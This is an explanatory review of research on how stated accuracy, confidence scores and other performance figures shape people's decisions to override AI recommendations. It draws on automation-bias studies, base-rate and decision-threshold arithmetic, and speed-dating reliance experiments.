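# How displayed performance figures affect human overrides of AI recommendations

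## What is an override, and what performance figures do people see?

People who work with AI systems often make the final decision on a system's recommendations, and many of them can see a figure for how well it performs. The figure may be a success rate from earlier testing, a confidence score beside each output or a tally of past results. Researchers have studied how people use automated advice since well before modern AI, mainly in aircraft cockpits, and later in medicine, military work and online experiments. Some have studied whether seeing performance figures changes how often people reject the advice, and whether people then reject it in the right cases.

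An override is a person's decision to reject or change an AI recommendation that would otherwise take effect. For example, a radiologist sees nothing wrong on a chest scan, but the AI has flagged a small nodule in the left lung, and the screen displays the system's accuracy as 90%. She can let the finding stand, which sends the patient for more tests, or override it by striking it out.

Whether she was right to override the AI depends on whether the patient has a nodule, and we can't tell that from the override alone. There are four possibilities.

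| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct override (the person catches the error) |

The terms are standard in recent research, including the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Both kinds of failure have long occurred outside the laboratory. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

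"Overreliance" in the table describes an outcome, but it can easily be read as meaning that the person trusted the machine too much. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word for this reason. They argue that several different mechanisms can produce the same error, and that a hospital that blames excess trust may choose retraining when the problem has another cause.

### Automation bias

The best-known proposed mechanism is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s with colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they looked for it in professional pilots flying simulated trips in highly computerised cockpits.

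Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the radiologist accepts a nodule that the scan doesn't support. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she overlooks a real tumour that the AI left unmarked. Omission errors are hard to capture in a count of overrides, because the AI showed no finding for her to reject.

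*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six directives that the instruments contradicted.

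On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, though the correct reading was on the same screen. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine *Aviation Today*, presented the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. That reading is fair but incomplete, because the aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses per 100 events against 84 for the unaided group.

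The aid's directives were right 94% of the time, but the students' average guess afterwards was 82%, so they did not follow it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. Students who guessed that it had given more wrong directives had followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text presents this correlation as evidence that people who rated the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the questionnaire asked how often the aid failed, so the negative correlation means that they tended to make more. The correlation may not show much about cause in any case, because students who caught more wrong directives were aware of more of them.

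In a follow-up with 144 students, neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive measurably changed commission or omission errors. Teaching students about automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors.

People also monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete with it for their attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Skitka's students were in this situation, as are most pilots and many radiologists.

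### What each figure says about one case

The 90% on the radiologist's screen is a stated accuracy, meaning the share of outputs that the developer or the hospital says the system got right in earlier testing. It is an average over a batch of old scans, both easy and hard. It applies to her own patients only to the extent that they resemble the patients in the test.

Observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs in her own use of the system, whether she counts them herself or someone reports the figure to her. It comes from the right patients, but the evidence accumulates slowly. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting its first ten cases all correct, and about a 26% chance of getting two or more wrong. Two colleagues who start using the same software in the same week could therefore form quite different views of it.

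Neither figure separates the cases the AI flags from those it doesn't, which matters a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose the AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 50 contain a nodule. It flags 45 of those and misses the other five. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 clear scans and leaves the remaining 855 unflagged.

| Figure | Question it answers | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | How often is the system right? | (45 + 855) / 1,000 | 90% |
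| Sensitivity (hit rate) | If there is a nodule, how often does the system flag it? | 45 / 50 | 90% |
| Specificity (correct-rejection rate) | If there is no nodule, how often does it stay silent? | 855 / 950 | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | If the system flags a nodule, how often is there one? | 45 / 140 | 32% |
| Negative predictive value | If the system stays silent, how often is the scan clear? | 855 / 860 | 99.4% |

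The radiologist is looking at a flag, so the figure that bears on her case is the 32%. The screen shows 90%, which is correct and describes something else. (Software that never flagged anything would score 95% on overall accuracy here.)

The gap comes from the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, work through a starker example, an airport scanner with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity where 1% of bags contain a threat. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a threat given an alarm is

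(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%.

Sensitivity and specificity are hard to use directly because the person has to combine them with a base rate they may not know. People also tend to neglect base rates, or to confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. A predictive value needs no such conversion, but it holds only in places where the condition is about as common as it was where the value was measured.

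Designers have faced this problem for decades. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba explained in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) that car collisions are so rare that even a very good detector will produce mostly false warnings. In a review from the same year, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They wrote that designers often cause these false alarms by ignoring the base rate when they choose how sensitive to make the alarm.

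People may also treat equal predictive values differently. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurry images for a target with help from a cueing system. In one version, the system's "target" and "no target" cues were each right 80% of the time. The students still paid to re-check the "no target" cues more often, perhaps because missing something feels worse than a false alarm.

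Some systems grade their alarms. A likelihood alarm might show "warning" when a threat is probable and "caution" when it is only possible, which in effect gives each grade its own positive predictive value. A confidence score goes further by giving the system's own estimate of the chance that each output is correct. It is the only figure here specific to the individual scan, but the estimate may be inaccurate.

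A confidence score can be taken at face value only if the system is calibrated, meaning that outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But a calibrated score isn't necessarily informative. If a system is right 90% of the time and attaches "90%" to every output, it is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist who already knows its overall accuracy learns nothing more from its scores.

### How studies measure willingness to override

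In most experiments, people give their own answer, see the AI's answer, and then make a final decision. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this procedure. It lets researchers distinguish people who were persuaded by the AI from people who already agreed with it.

Suppose a reader judges whether each of 100 scans shows a nodule, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The reader's first judgment differs from the AI's on 30 scans, of which the AI is right on 15 and wrong on 15. After seeing the AI's answers, the reader switches to them on 12 of the 15 scans where the AI is right and on six of the 15 where it is wrong.

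| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | 88% |
| Override rate | Recommendations the person rejects, out of all cases | 12% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer, out of first disagreements | 60% |
| Error-catching rate | Wrong recommendations the person overrides, out of all wrong recommendations | 45% |
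| Relative AI reliance | Changes to the AI's answer, out of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Own answers kept, out of cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 60% |

All six describe the same reader on the same afternoon. The reader is right on 86 scans, compared with 80 for either the reader or the AI alone. If the reader had given way on every disagreement, agreement and switching would both have risen to 100%, but accuracy would have dropped to 80%. A second reader could also override the AI on 12 scans, but only on scans where the AI was right, and so catch none of its errors. Agreement, switching and the override rate measure how much people defer to a system, but not whether they defer at the right moments. To measure that, a study has to score the overrides against the truth.

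Even "overreliance" has more than one formula. The most natural is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, which for this reader is 11 out of 20, or 55%. Raees and Papangelis instead count only the correct first answers that a person abandoned and divide by all initial disagreements with the AI, which gives six out of 30, or 20%. The figures differ partly because the second formula doesn't count the five scans on which the reader and the AI independently made the same mistake, since the advice changed nothing there. Both formulas are valid, but a 55% from a study that uses one is not comparable with a 20% from a study that uses the other.

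When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a price, researchers often use a measure called weight of advice. It is how far the person moved from their first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system. These ratings are easy to collect but a poor guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores.

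### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See explained this mismatch in *Trust in automation* (2004), and later researchers still use their explanation. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on trust but also on workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on. For example, an operator can trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

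On this account, people should trust a system as much as its capability warrants. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Lee and See also call this match between trust and capability "calibration", but here the word describes a person's attitude, not a confidence score.

They add two further requirements that bear directly on performance figures. The first is resolution, meaning that trust should change by a fitting amount when capability changes. The second is specificity (unrelated to the statistical term), meaning that trust should attach to particular functions of a system and particular moments of its operation. A single accuracy figure could at best correct the radiologist's average level of trust. It gives her no reason to trust the system more on one scan than on the next, so she could believe the correct figure and still reject the wrong findings. Confidence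 scores and graded alarms are meant to provide this case-by-case information.

Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust in a system: its performance, the process by which it works, and its designers' purpose. An accuracy figure covers only performance. They suggest that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and that understanding the process and purpose can make it more stable. If the radiologist knows only the 90% figure about the software, a few wrong flags in her first week may make her stop looking at its flags.

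## When should a performance figure change the decision to override?

Whether the radiologist should stop looking at the flags depends on how likely a flag is to be correct and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A performance figure helps estimate only the first.

Medicine has a standard way to combine them. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe a model by Pauker and Kassirer of when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds

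threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. At that probability the expected costs of treating and not treating are equal.

Overriding a "safe" recommendation works the same way, except that B is the harm from a missed danger and H is the harm from a needless stop. If a missed danger is ten times as harmful as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. It rises to 50% if the two are equally harmful.

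This model is a standard for judging decisions, and people often don't meet it. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' thresholds in practice have looked very different from the model's. The model also assumes that no more information is available. Someone who can order another test or call a colleague may do better that way than by either following or overriding the AI's recommendation.

### Combining the AI's answer with one's own

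Suppose an engineer decides whether factory pumps can keep running. Only doubtful pumps reach her, and half of them are dangerous. An AI that is right 90% of the time labels one pump "safe". The engineer, who is right 80% of the time, inspects it and judges it dangerous. Assume for now that their errors are independent and that each is equally accurate on safe and dangerous pumps.

This disagreement arises either because the pump is safe and she is wrong (relative weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) or because the pump is dangerous and the AI is wrong (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The odds are 9 to 4 that the pump is safe, so the chance of danger is 4/13, or 31%.

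The AI is probably right that the pump is safe, but she should still shut it down if leaving a dangerous pump running is ten times as bad as a needless shutdown. Over 13 such pumps, following the AI would leave four dangerous ones running, which is as bad as 40 needless shutdowns, while overriding it would cause nine. Someone who later checked her decisions against the pumps' actual condition would record nine cases of underreliance, although overriding was the right policy for all 13.

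| AI's label | Engineer's judgment | Chance of danger | Best action if a miss costs 10 times a needless stop | Best action if they cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 3% | Run | Run |
| Safe | Unsafe | 31% | Stop (override) | Run |
| Unsafe | Safe | 69% | Stop | Stop |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 97% | Stop | Stop |

At ten to one, she should override "safe" labels when she disagrees with them, but never "unsafe" ones. A "safe" label alone leaves a 10% chance of danger, just over the threshold, so the pump should run only if she also thinks it is safe.

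If the costs are equal, she should never override this AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the general rule that a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer when the two disagree and her confidence in her own answer is no higher than the AI's accuracy. The cutoff moves if her employer penalises visible reliance on AI, because she then has a reason to keep some answers that she knows are less likely to be right than the AI's.

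A performance figure should change the engineer's decision only when it moves the chance of danger across her threshold. If the AI's stated accuracy were 95% instead of 90%, the chance of danger in this disagreement would fall from 31% to 17%, and she should still override. She should defer only when the stated accuracy passes about 97.6%. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, she should defer above 80%, so going from 90% to 95% would not change her decision either.

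The decision also depends on how common dangerous pumps are. If one pump in 100 were dangerous instead of one in two, the chance of danger after the same disagreement would be only 0.4%, and she should let the pump run. This reasoning assumes that the displayed accuracy is correct and that the costs include every harm that matters.

### When the errors overlap

The example's weakest assumption is that the engineer's and the AI's errors are independent, since the same faulty pressure gauge could mislead both. If their accuracies stay at 80% and 90% but she is wrong on half of the pumps that the AI gets wrong, they disagree on 20 of every 100 pumps, and the AI is wrong on five of those. The chance of danger when she objects to a "safe" label is then 25%. If she shares nine of the AI's ten errors, with the same accuracies, that chance is 8%, and she should defer.

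People and AI systems seem to find the same cases hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In cases where one person and the AI disagreed, a second person working without the AI's advice was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If people and the AI made errors independently, those two figures would be about the same.

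Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model what happens when people ignore this overlap. In their model, the person and the AI each have a set of cues, some of which they share. Someone who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence counts the shared cues twice but her private cues only once, so a misleading shared cue can outweigh a correct private one. When the overlap is large enough, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to double-count. Some distrust of the AI can offset this error, so full trust isn't always best, even when she knows how accurate the AI is.

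Kong and colleagues also fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models from 2024. This help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. Correcting that distrust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama. The overlap was small, so this dataset is a weak test of how badly people double-count.

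A stated accuracy measures how well the AI does alone, which can differ greatly from what it adds to a person's judgment. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call what the AI adds its marginal value. They define this as the best result achievable with the AI and the person's knowledge together, minus the best achievable with that knowledge alone. An AI that mostly repeats test results a doctor has already read may be very accurate and add almost nothing. An AI whose evidence is weak on its own can still add a lot. With a rare disease, for example, the doctor's evidence and the AI's may justify treatment together when neither would alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a decision-maker who is unsure how the AI's errors are related to her own. If they may be positively correlated,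 she can safely use less of what the AI adds.

### Alarms for rare dangers

A low base rate makes most alarms false, as it did with the radiologist's flags. If the same 90% accurate AI screened all 10,000 pumps in a factory, and 1% of them were dangerous, it would raise 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real.

If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless stop, an engineer with no other evidence should reject these alarms, but only just. Following all 1,080 would cause 990 needless stops, while rejecting them all would miss 90 dangers, which is as bad as 900 needless stops. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad, the threshold for acting drops to a 4.8% chance that the alarm is real, and she should act on every alarm even though 11 out of 12 are false.

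*ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), gives the real example of an approved tool for finding unexpected blood clots in the lungs, which has 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, the tool's accuracy is 95%, yet 63% of its flags are false alarms. Studies submitted to regulators commonly use samples in which about half the patients have the disease. In such a sample, about 95% of the tool's flags would be correct.

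The gap is even wider for rarer conditions. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tested algorithms that search health records for undiagnosed patients. Their median specificity was 99.997%, but their median positive predictive value was about 3%.

Klontzas and colleagues conclude that the clot detector's low predictive value would have made it clear that hospitals should not deploy it. That conclusion seems hasty. If 37% of flags are real, checking a flag is worthwhile whenever a missed clot does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a needless check, which is presumably true when the check is a second look at a scan. Giving blood thinners because of a flag is harder to justify, because needless treatment is more harmful than a needless second look. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding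 detection* also separates checking from treatment, in its case for brain bleeds. Around 40–50% of alerts are false among unselected emergency patients, but it describes this as manageable because an alert brings a radiologist to the scan sooner and does not decide the treatment.

### How overriding less can raise accuracy and let more errors through

The same costs matter when judging a person's record over many cases. For yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the accuracy of the person and the AI together is

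accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (error-catching rate),

where a is the AI's accuracy. Suppose a is 0.9, and a person follows 95% of the right advice and catches 40% of the errors. Their joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 89.5%. Then the person sees an impressive performance figure and becomes more deferential, following 98% of the right advice but catching only 20% of the errors. Accuracy rises to 90.2%.

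This change would look like an improvement in an experiment that measured only accuracy, but wrong advice now gets through in 8% of all cases instead of 6%. Per 1,000 cases, the person makes 27 fewer needless overrides and lets through 20 more errors. The change has made things worse if an error that gets through does more than 1.35 times as much harm as a needless override. If it does ten times as much, the total harm per 1,000 cases rises from the equivalent of 645 needless overrides to 818. The total for the AI alone would be 1,000, so the original, more sceptical person reduced the harm considerably despite being slightly less accurate than the AI.

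Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated the range of accuracy possible for each share of AI advice a person follows. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, someone who follows seven out of ten recommendations could be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate, depending on which seven they follow.

They illustrate the problem with two imaginary interventions, such as two kinds of explanation. Before either intervention, people follow half of the AI's advice at random, so they are 50% accurate. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%. After the first, people follow 30% of the advice. All the advice they follow is right, and they catch every error, but they also reject a lot of good advice. After the second, they follow 90% of the advice and catch no errors, because every override rejects good advice.

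There is also a limit to how often a person can override an AI and still improve on its accuracy. If the AI is 90% accurate, the person must follow at least 80% of its advice. Someone who follows less than that overrides more than 20 recommendations in every 100, and at most ten of those can be wrong, so they override more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues applied the analysis to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was correct about 67% of the time. Participants shown one type of explanation followed 86% of its advice and reached 61.5% accuracy. They overrode the AI correctly in 4.1% of all decisions and mistakenly in 10%, so they would have been more accurate if they had never overridden it.

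Small samples can hide this. If seven of an AI's ten recommendations are right, a person who follows seven at random and overrides the other three has an 18% chance of beating the AI.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure these two losses separately in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure reliance by the switch fraction and compare the person's results with those of idealised decision-makers.

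The reader in the earlier example disagreed with the AI on 30 of 100 scans, and the AI was right on 15 of those. The reader switched to the AI's answer on 12 of the 15 it got right and on six of the 15 it got wrong.

| Decision-maker | Scans right |
|---|---|
| Always uses the same source, whichever is better overall (the baseline) | 80 |
| The actual reader | 86 |
| Switches 18 times, like the reader, but in the best 18 cases | 92 |
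| Switches in exactly the right cases (the benchmark) | 95 |

The maximum possible gain over the baseline is 15 scans. The reader loses three of these by switching too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and six by switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. This maximum is generous because it assumes that somebody could always tell which answer was right. In principle, the benchmark is a rational person who knows only the probabilities, given what is on the screen. Guo and colleagues mainly used the generous version as an upper bound, then checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate.

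A reanalysis of three experiments included one by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not help, which the original paper attributed to overreliance. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI too often, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so making them more sceptical would not have helped much.

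In another study, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than they were (87% against 51%, according to Berger and colleagues) that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explanation, and a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people work out when the AI was the better judge, which is a little puzzling because the figure was the same for every review.

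Their measure can also be used when some errors are worse than others, since it counts losses in whatever payoff the researcher chooses. For example, a missed danger can count ten times as much as a needless stop.

### When someone cannot tell good advice from bad

Some people have no ability to tell right advice from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues show that such a person's expected accuracy is

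A × a + (1 − A) × (1 − a),

where A is the share of advice followed. For any AI that is right more than half the time, this rises steadily with A, so the best policy is to follow everything. It may seem sensible to follow a 90% accurate AI 90% of the time, but someone who does so at random will be right only 82% of the time.

This assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. If they don't, a person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones should still treat all recommendations of the same kind alike, but that may mean rejecting them all. If one error costs ten times as much as the other, an engineer in this position should stop every doubtful pump that the AI labels "safe" and ignore every alarm in the factory-wide screening.

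Most people can distinguish correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, but only slightly. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The signal detection measure of this ability, d′, is the distance between the two rates in standard-normal units. Here it is about 0.43, where 0 would mean no ability.

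In every 100 cases, people disagreed with the AI on about 34, and the AI was right on 21 of those. People ended up right on between 17 and 18 of the 34, so they would have been more accurate if they had always switched to the AI's answer. But they would also have adopted about 13 wrong answers instead of about three. If adopting a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one, they did better than they would have by always switching.

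Berger and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by having a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decide when the first person and the AI disagree. This was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall, but the tiebreakers rejected fewer of the AI's errors.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that combining a person's judgment with an AI's can reduce accuracy even when both are perfectly calibrated. Any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, be less accurate than the less accurate of the two alone, unless it always defers to the same one. Averaging the probabilities can fail in this way, and so can going with whoever is more confident.

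A person's confidence can be right on average but badly wrong in the cases where the AI disagrees. Suppose a doctor is 90% confident on each of 100 scans and is right on 90 of them. The AI disagrees with her on 12 scans, including all ten that she got wrong. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, yet she is right in only two of the 12 disagreements. To decide whether to override, she needs to know how often she was right when they disagreed in the past, and she can't learn that from her confidence or the AI's accuracy.

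The theorem allows one exception, which is that deferring to a party is always safe if that party is completely certain and calibrated. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. That is a cautious rule for someone who cares only about accuracy and doesn't know how the two parties' errors are related, but it would be a poor rule for the engineer, who should shut down a pump at a 31% chance of danger.

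## Do people override less when told the AI is accurate?

In experiments, people tend to override an AI less when its stated accuracy is high. The effect is modest, and it shrinks once people have seen some of the AI's results for themselves. Stated accuracies of 60% or 70% barely change how often people override it.

### The speed-dating experiment

The standard reference is *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). The researchers recruited 1,994 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates, including what one of the two daters looked for in a partner and how they had rated the other. For each date, the participant predicted whether that dater wanted to see the other again, saw a machine learning model's prediction,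 and could then change their answer.

One group saw no figure for the model's accuracy. Four others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier speed daters, and saw a reminder of the figure beside every prediction. All five groups saw the same predictions about the same dates, so the groups differed only in what they read about accuracy. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on test data but made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment.

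After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed each worker their own accuracy and the model's. The model's accuracy was 80% for everyone. Workers never learned whether any particular prediction was right.

Yin's team measured the effect with η², the share of the variation between people that the stated accuracy accounts for.

| Measure | η² before feedback | η² after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
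| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

All six effects are statistically significant, but the largest explains only about 6% of the variation. The rest comes from other things, such as how sure people were of their own answers.

Before feedback, people told the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like people given no figure, and those told 90% behaved much like those told 95%. Nearly all of the significant differences were between these two clusters. People seem to have judged the model either "good" or "nothing special" rather than adjusting gradually to the percentage.

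In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people who were not told the model's accuracy gave final answers that agreed with the model's about 75% of the time, and they switched to its answer in about 30% of initial disagreements. Among people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate, agreement was about 80%. If all groups initially disagreed with the model equally often, these averages imply that switching rose from 30% to roughly 44%, and that overrides fell from about 25 to 20 in every 100 predictions.

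Agreement and switching rates can't show whether people were right to give up those overrides, and Yin's team did not report how often people caught the model's errors. But only 3.4% of workers were at least as accurate as the model on the first 20 dates. On a yes-or-no question, when someone is less accurate than the model, the model must be right in most of their disagreements. So nearly everyone was rejecting more good advice than bad, and a high accuracy figure moved them toward the model's answers, which would usually raise their accuracy.

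The experiment also tested a bonus for accuracy. All workers earned $1.50, and some could earn another $0.10 for each correct final answer, up to $4 in all. The bonus had no detectable effect on switching, agreement or trust.

The bonus made every correct answer worth more by the same amount, so neither kind of mistake became worse relative to the other. Under the threshold model, the best decision therefore stayed the same. The bonus might still have made people try harder, but apparently it didn't. This result may not mean that people treat AI advice the same way whatever is at stake, because the bonus didn't test what they do when one mistake is ten times as bad as the other.

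### When people have seen the results

The stated accuracy had less influence after the feedback screen. People who had read 70% no longer behaved measurably differently from those who had read 90% or 95%. Only the difference between the 60% group and the two highest groups appeared with any regularity.

Yin's team ran a second and a third experiment to see whether this result depended on the 80% figure. In the second, the model was right on either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 dates. The third also varied the observed accuracy, but everyone then saw identical predictions on the last 20 dates, so the team could directly compare people who had seen good and bad records.

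| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy at feedback | Did the stated accuracy still affect switching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| Second | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectably |
| Second | 757 | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| Third | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at every level |

The third experiment also showed that a better record made people switch more, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

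The second and third experiments seem to give conflicting results on what happens after a poor record. Yin's team suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small to produce a detectable difference, and that the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough. This is plausible because the two experiments had groups of similar size.

How much people should have kept believing the stated figure depends on how far the observed score was from it. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of scoring 16 or fewer out of 20, so someone who read "90%" and then saw 80% had no strong reason to drop the original figure. Larger gaps are much stronger evidence against the stated figure, since the same model would score 11 or fewer in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20, and a model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right in about one in 27,000.

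By that standard, people held on to the stated figure for too long. After a perfect record, those who had read "60%" still switched less than those who had read "90%", although the record made 60% very unlikely for dates like these. In the third experiment, people who had read "90%" and then seen 11 out of 20 still switched more than people who had read "50%". Yin's team also worry about the opposite mistake, that a few early failures put people off an accurate model. Both can happen because 20 cases are strong evidence against a figure only if it is far off.

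People in all ten groups of the first experiment (five stated accuracies, each with and without the bonus) followed the model more after the feedback. This included people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and had just learned that it was right only 80% of the time. If they were comparing the model's performance with its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less.

Yin's team think that people compared the model's accuracy with their own. Most had just found out that they were worse at the task than the model. The most useful evidence for this explanation comes from 176 workers whose own accuracy fell between the model's stated accuracy of 60% or 70% and the 80% they observed. If they had judged the model by its stated accuracy, they would have concluded that they were better than it. Instead, they switched to its answer more often after the feedback. The increase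 ranged from 11 to 23 percentage points across groups, but it was clearly significant only in the two larger ones.

The one exception was people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. They did not follow it more, even if their own accuracy was below 55%. A large enough disappointment may cancel out the effect of comparing the model's accuracy with one's own.

This analysis was exploratory, and everyone saw the feedback screen, so some of the increase could have come from practice or fatigue. Still, it suggests that people lacked information about their own accuracy as much as about the model's. Yin's team recommend asking people to make predictions on their own first so they can learn how accurate they are.

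The result also seems at odds with a well-known finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people. One difference is that the speed-dating workers saw only a summary of the model's accuracy alongside their own, and never watched it make individual mistakes.

### Why people still override so often

He and colleagues considered whether the remaining overrides happen because people don't really grasp what an accuracy percentage means. They had 281 people predict the outcome of loan applications with help from an AI that was 75% accurate. Some saw no information about the AI's accuracy, some saw the percentage, and some saw the percentage with an analogy to something more familiar. A second study gave 248 people analogies from several different domains, in case the choice of domain had affected the first study's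 results.

The analogies slightly improved how much people said they trusted the system, but neither study found that the analogies helped people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. This was true even of people who were poor with numbers, who should have benefited most. Of the personal traits measured, only a general tendency to trust automated systems clearly predicted reliance.

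He's team conclude that the more likely problem is that people overestimate their own skill. Someone who understands that an AI is right 75% of the time will still reject its advice if she thinks she is right 85% of the time. This explanation fits the speed-dating results, but He's team offer it as a direction for further work, and their null result has another possible cause. In the speed-dating experiment, figures of 60% and 70% made no difference before feedback, so 75% may also be too low to change people's behaviour, however well they understand it.

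*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports further evidence of overconfidence from an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, and much of this under-response came from overestimating the precision of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

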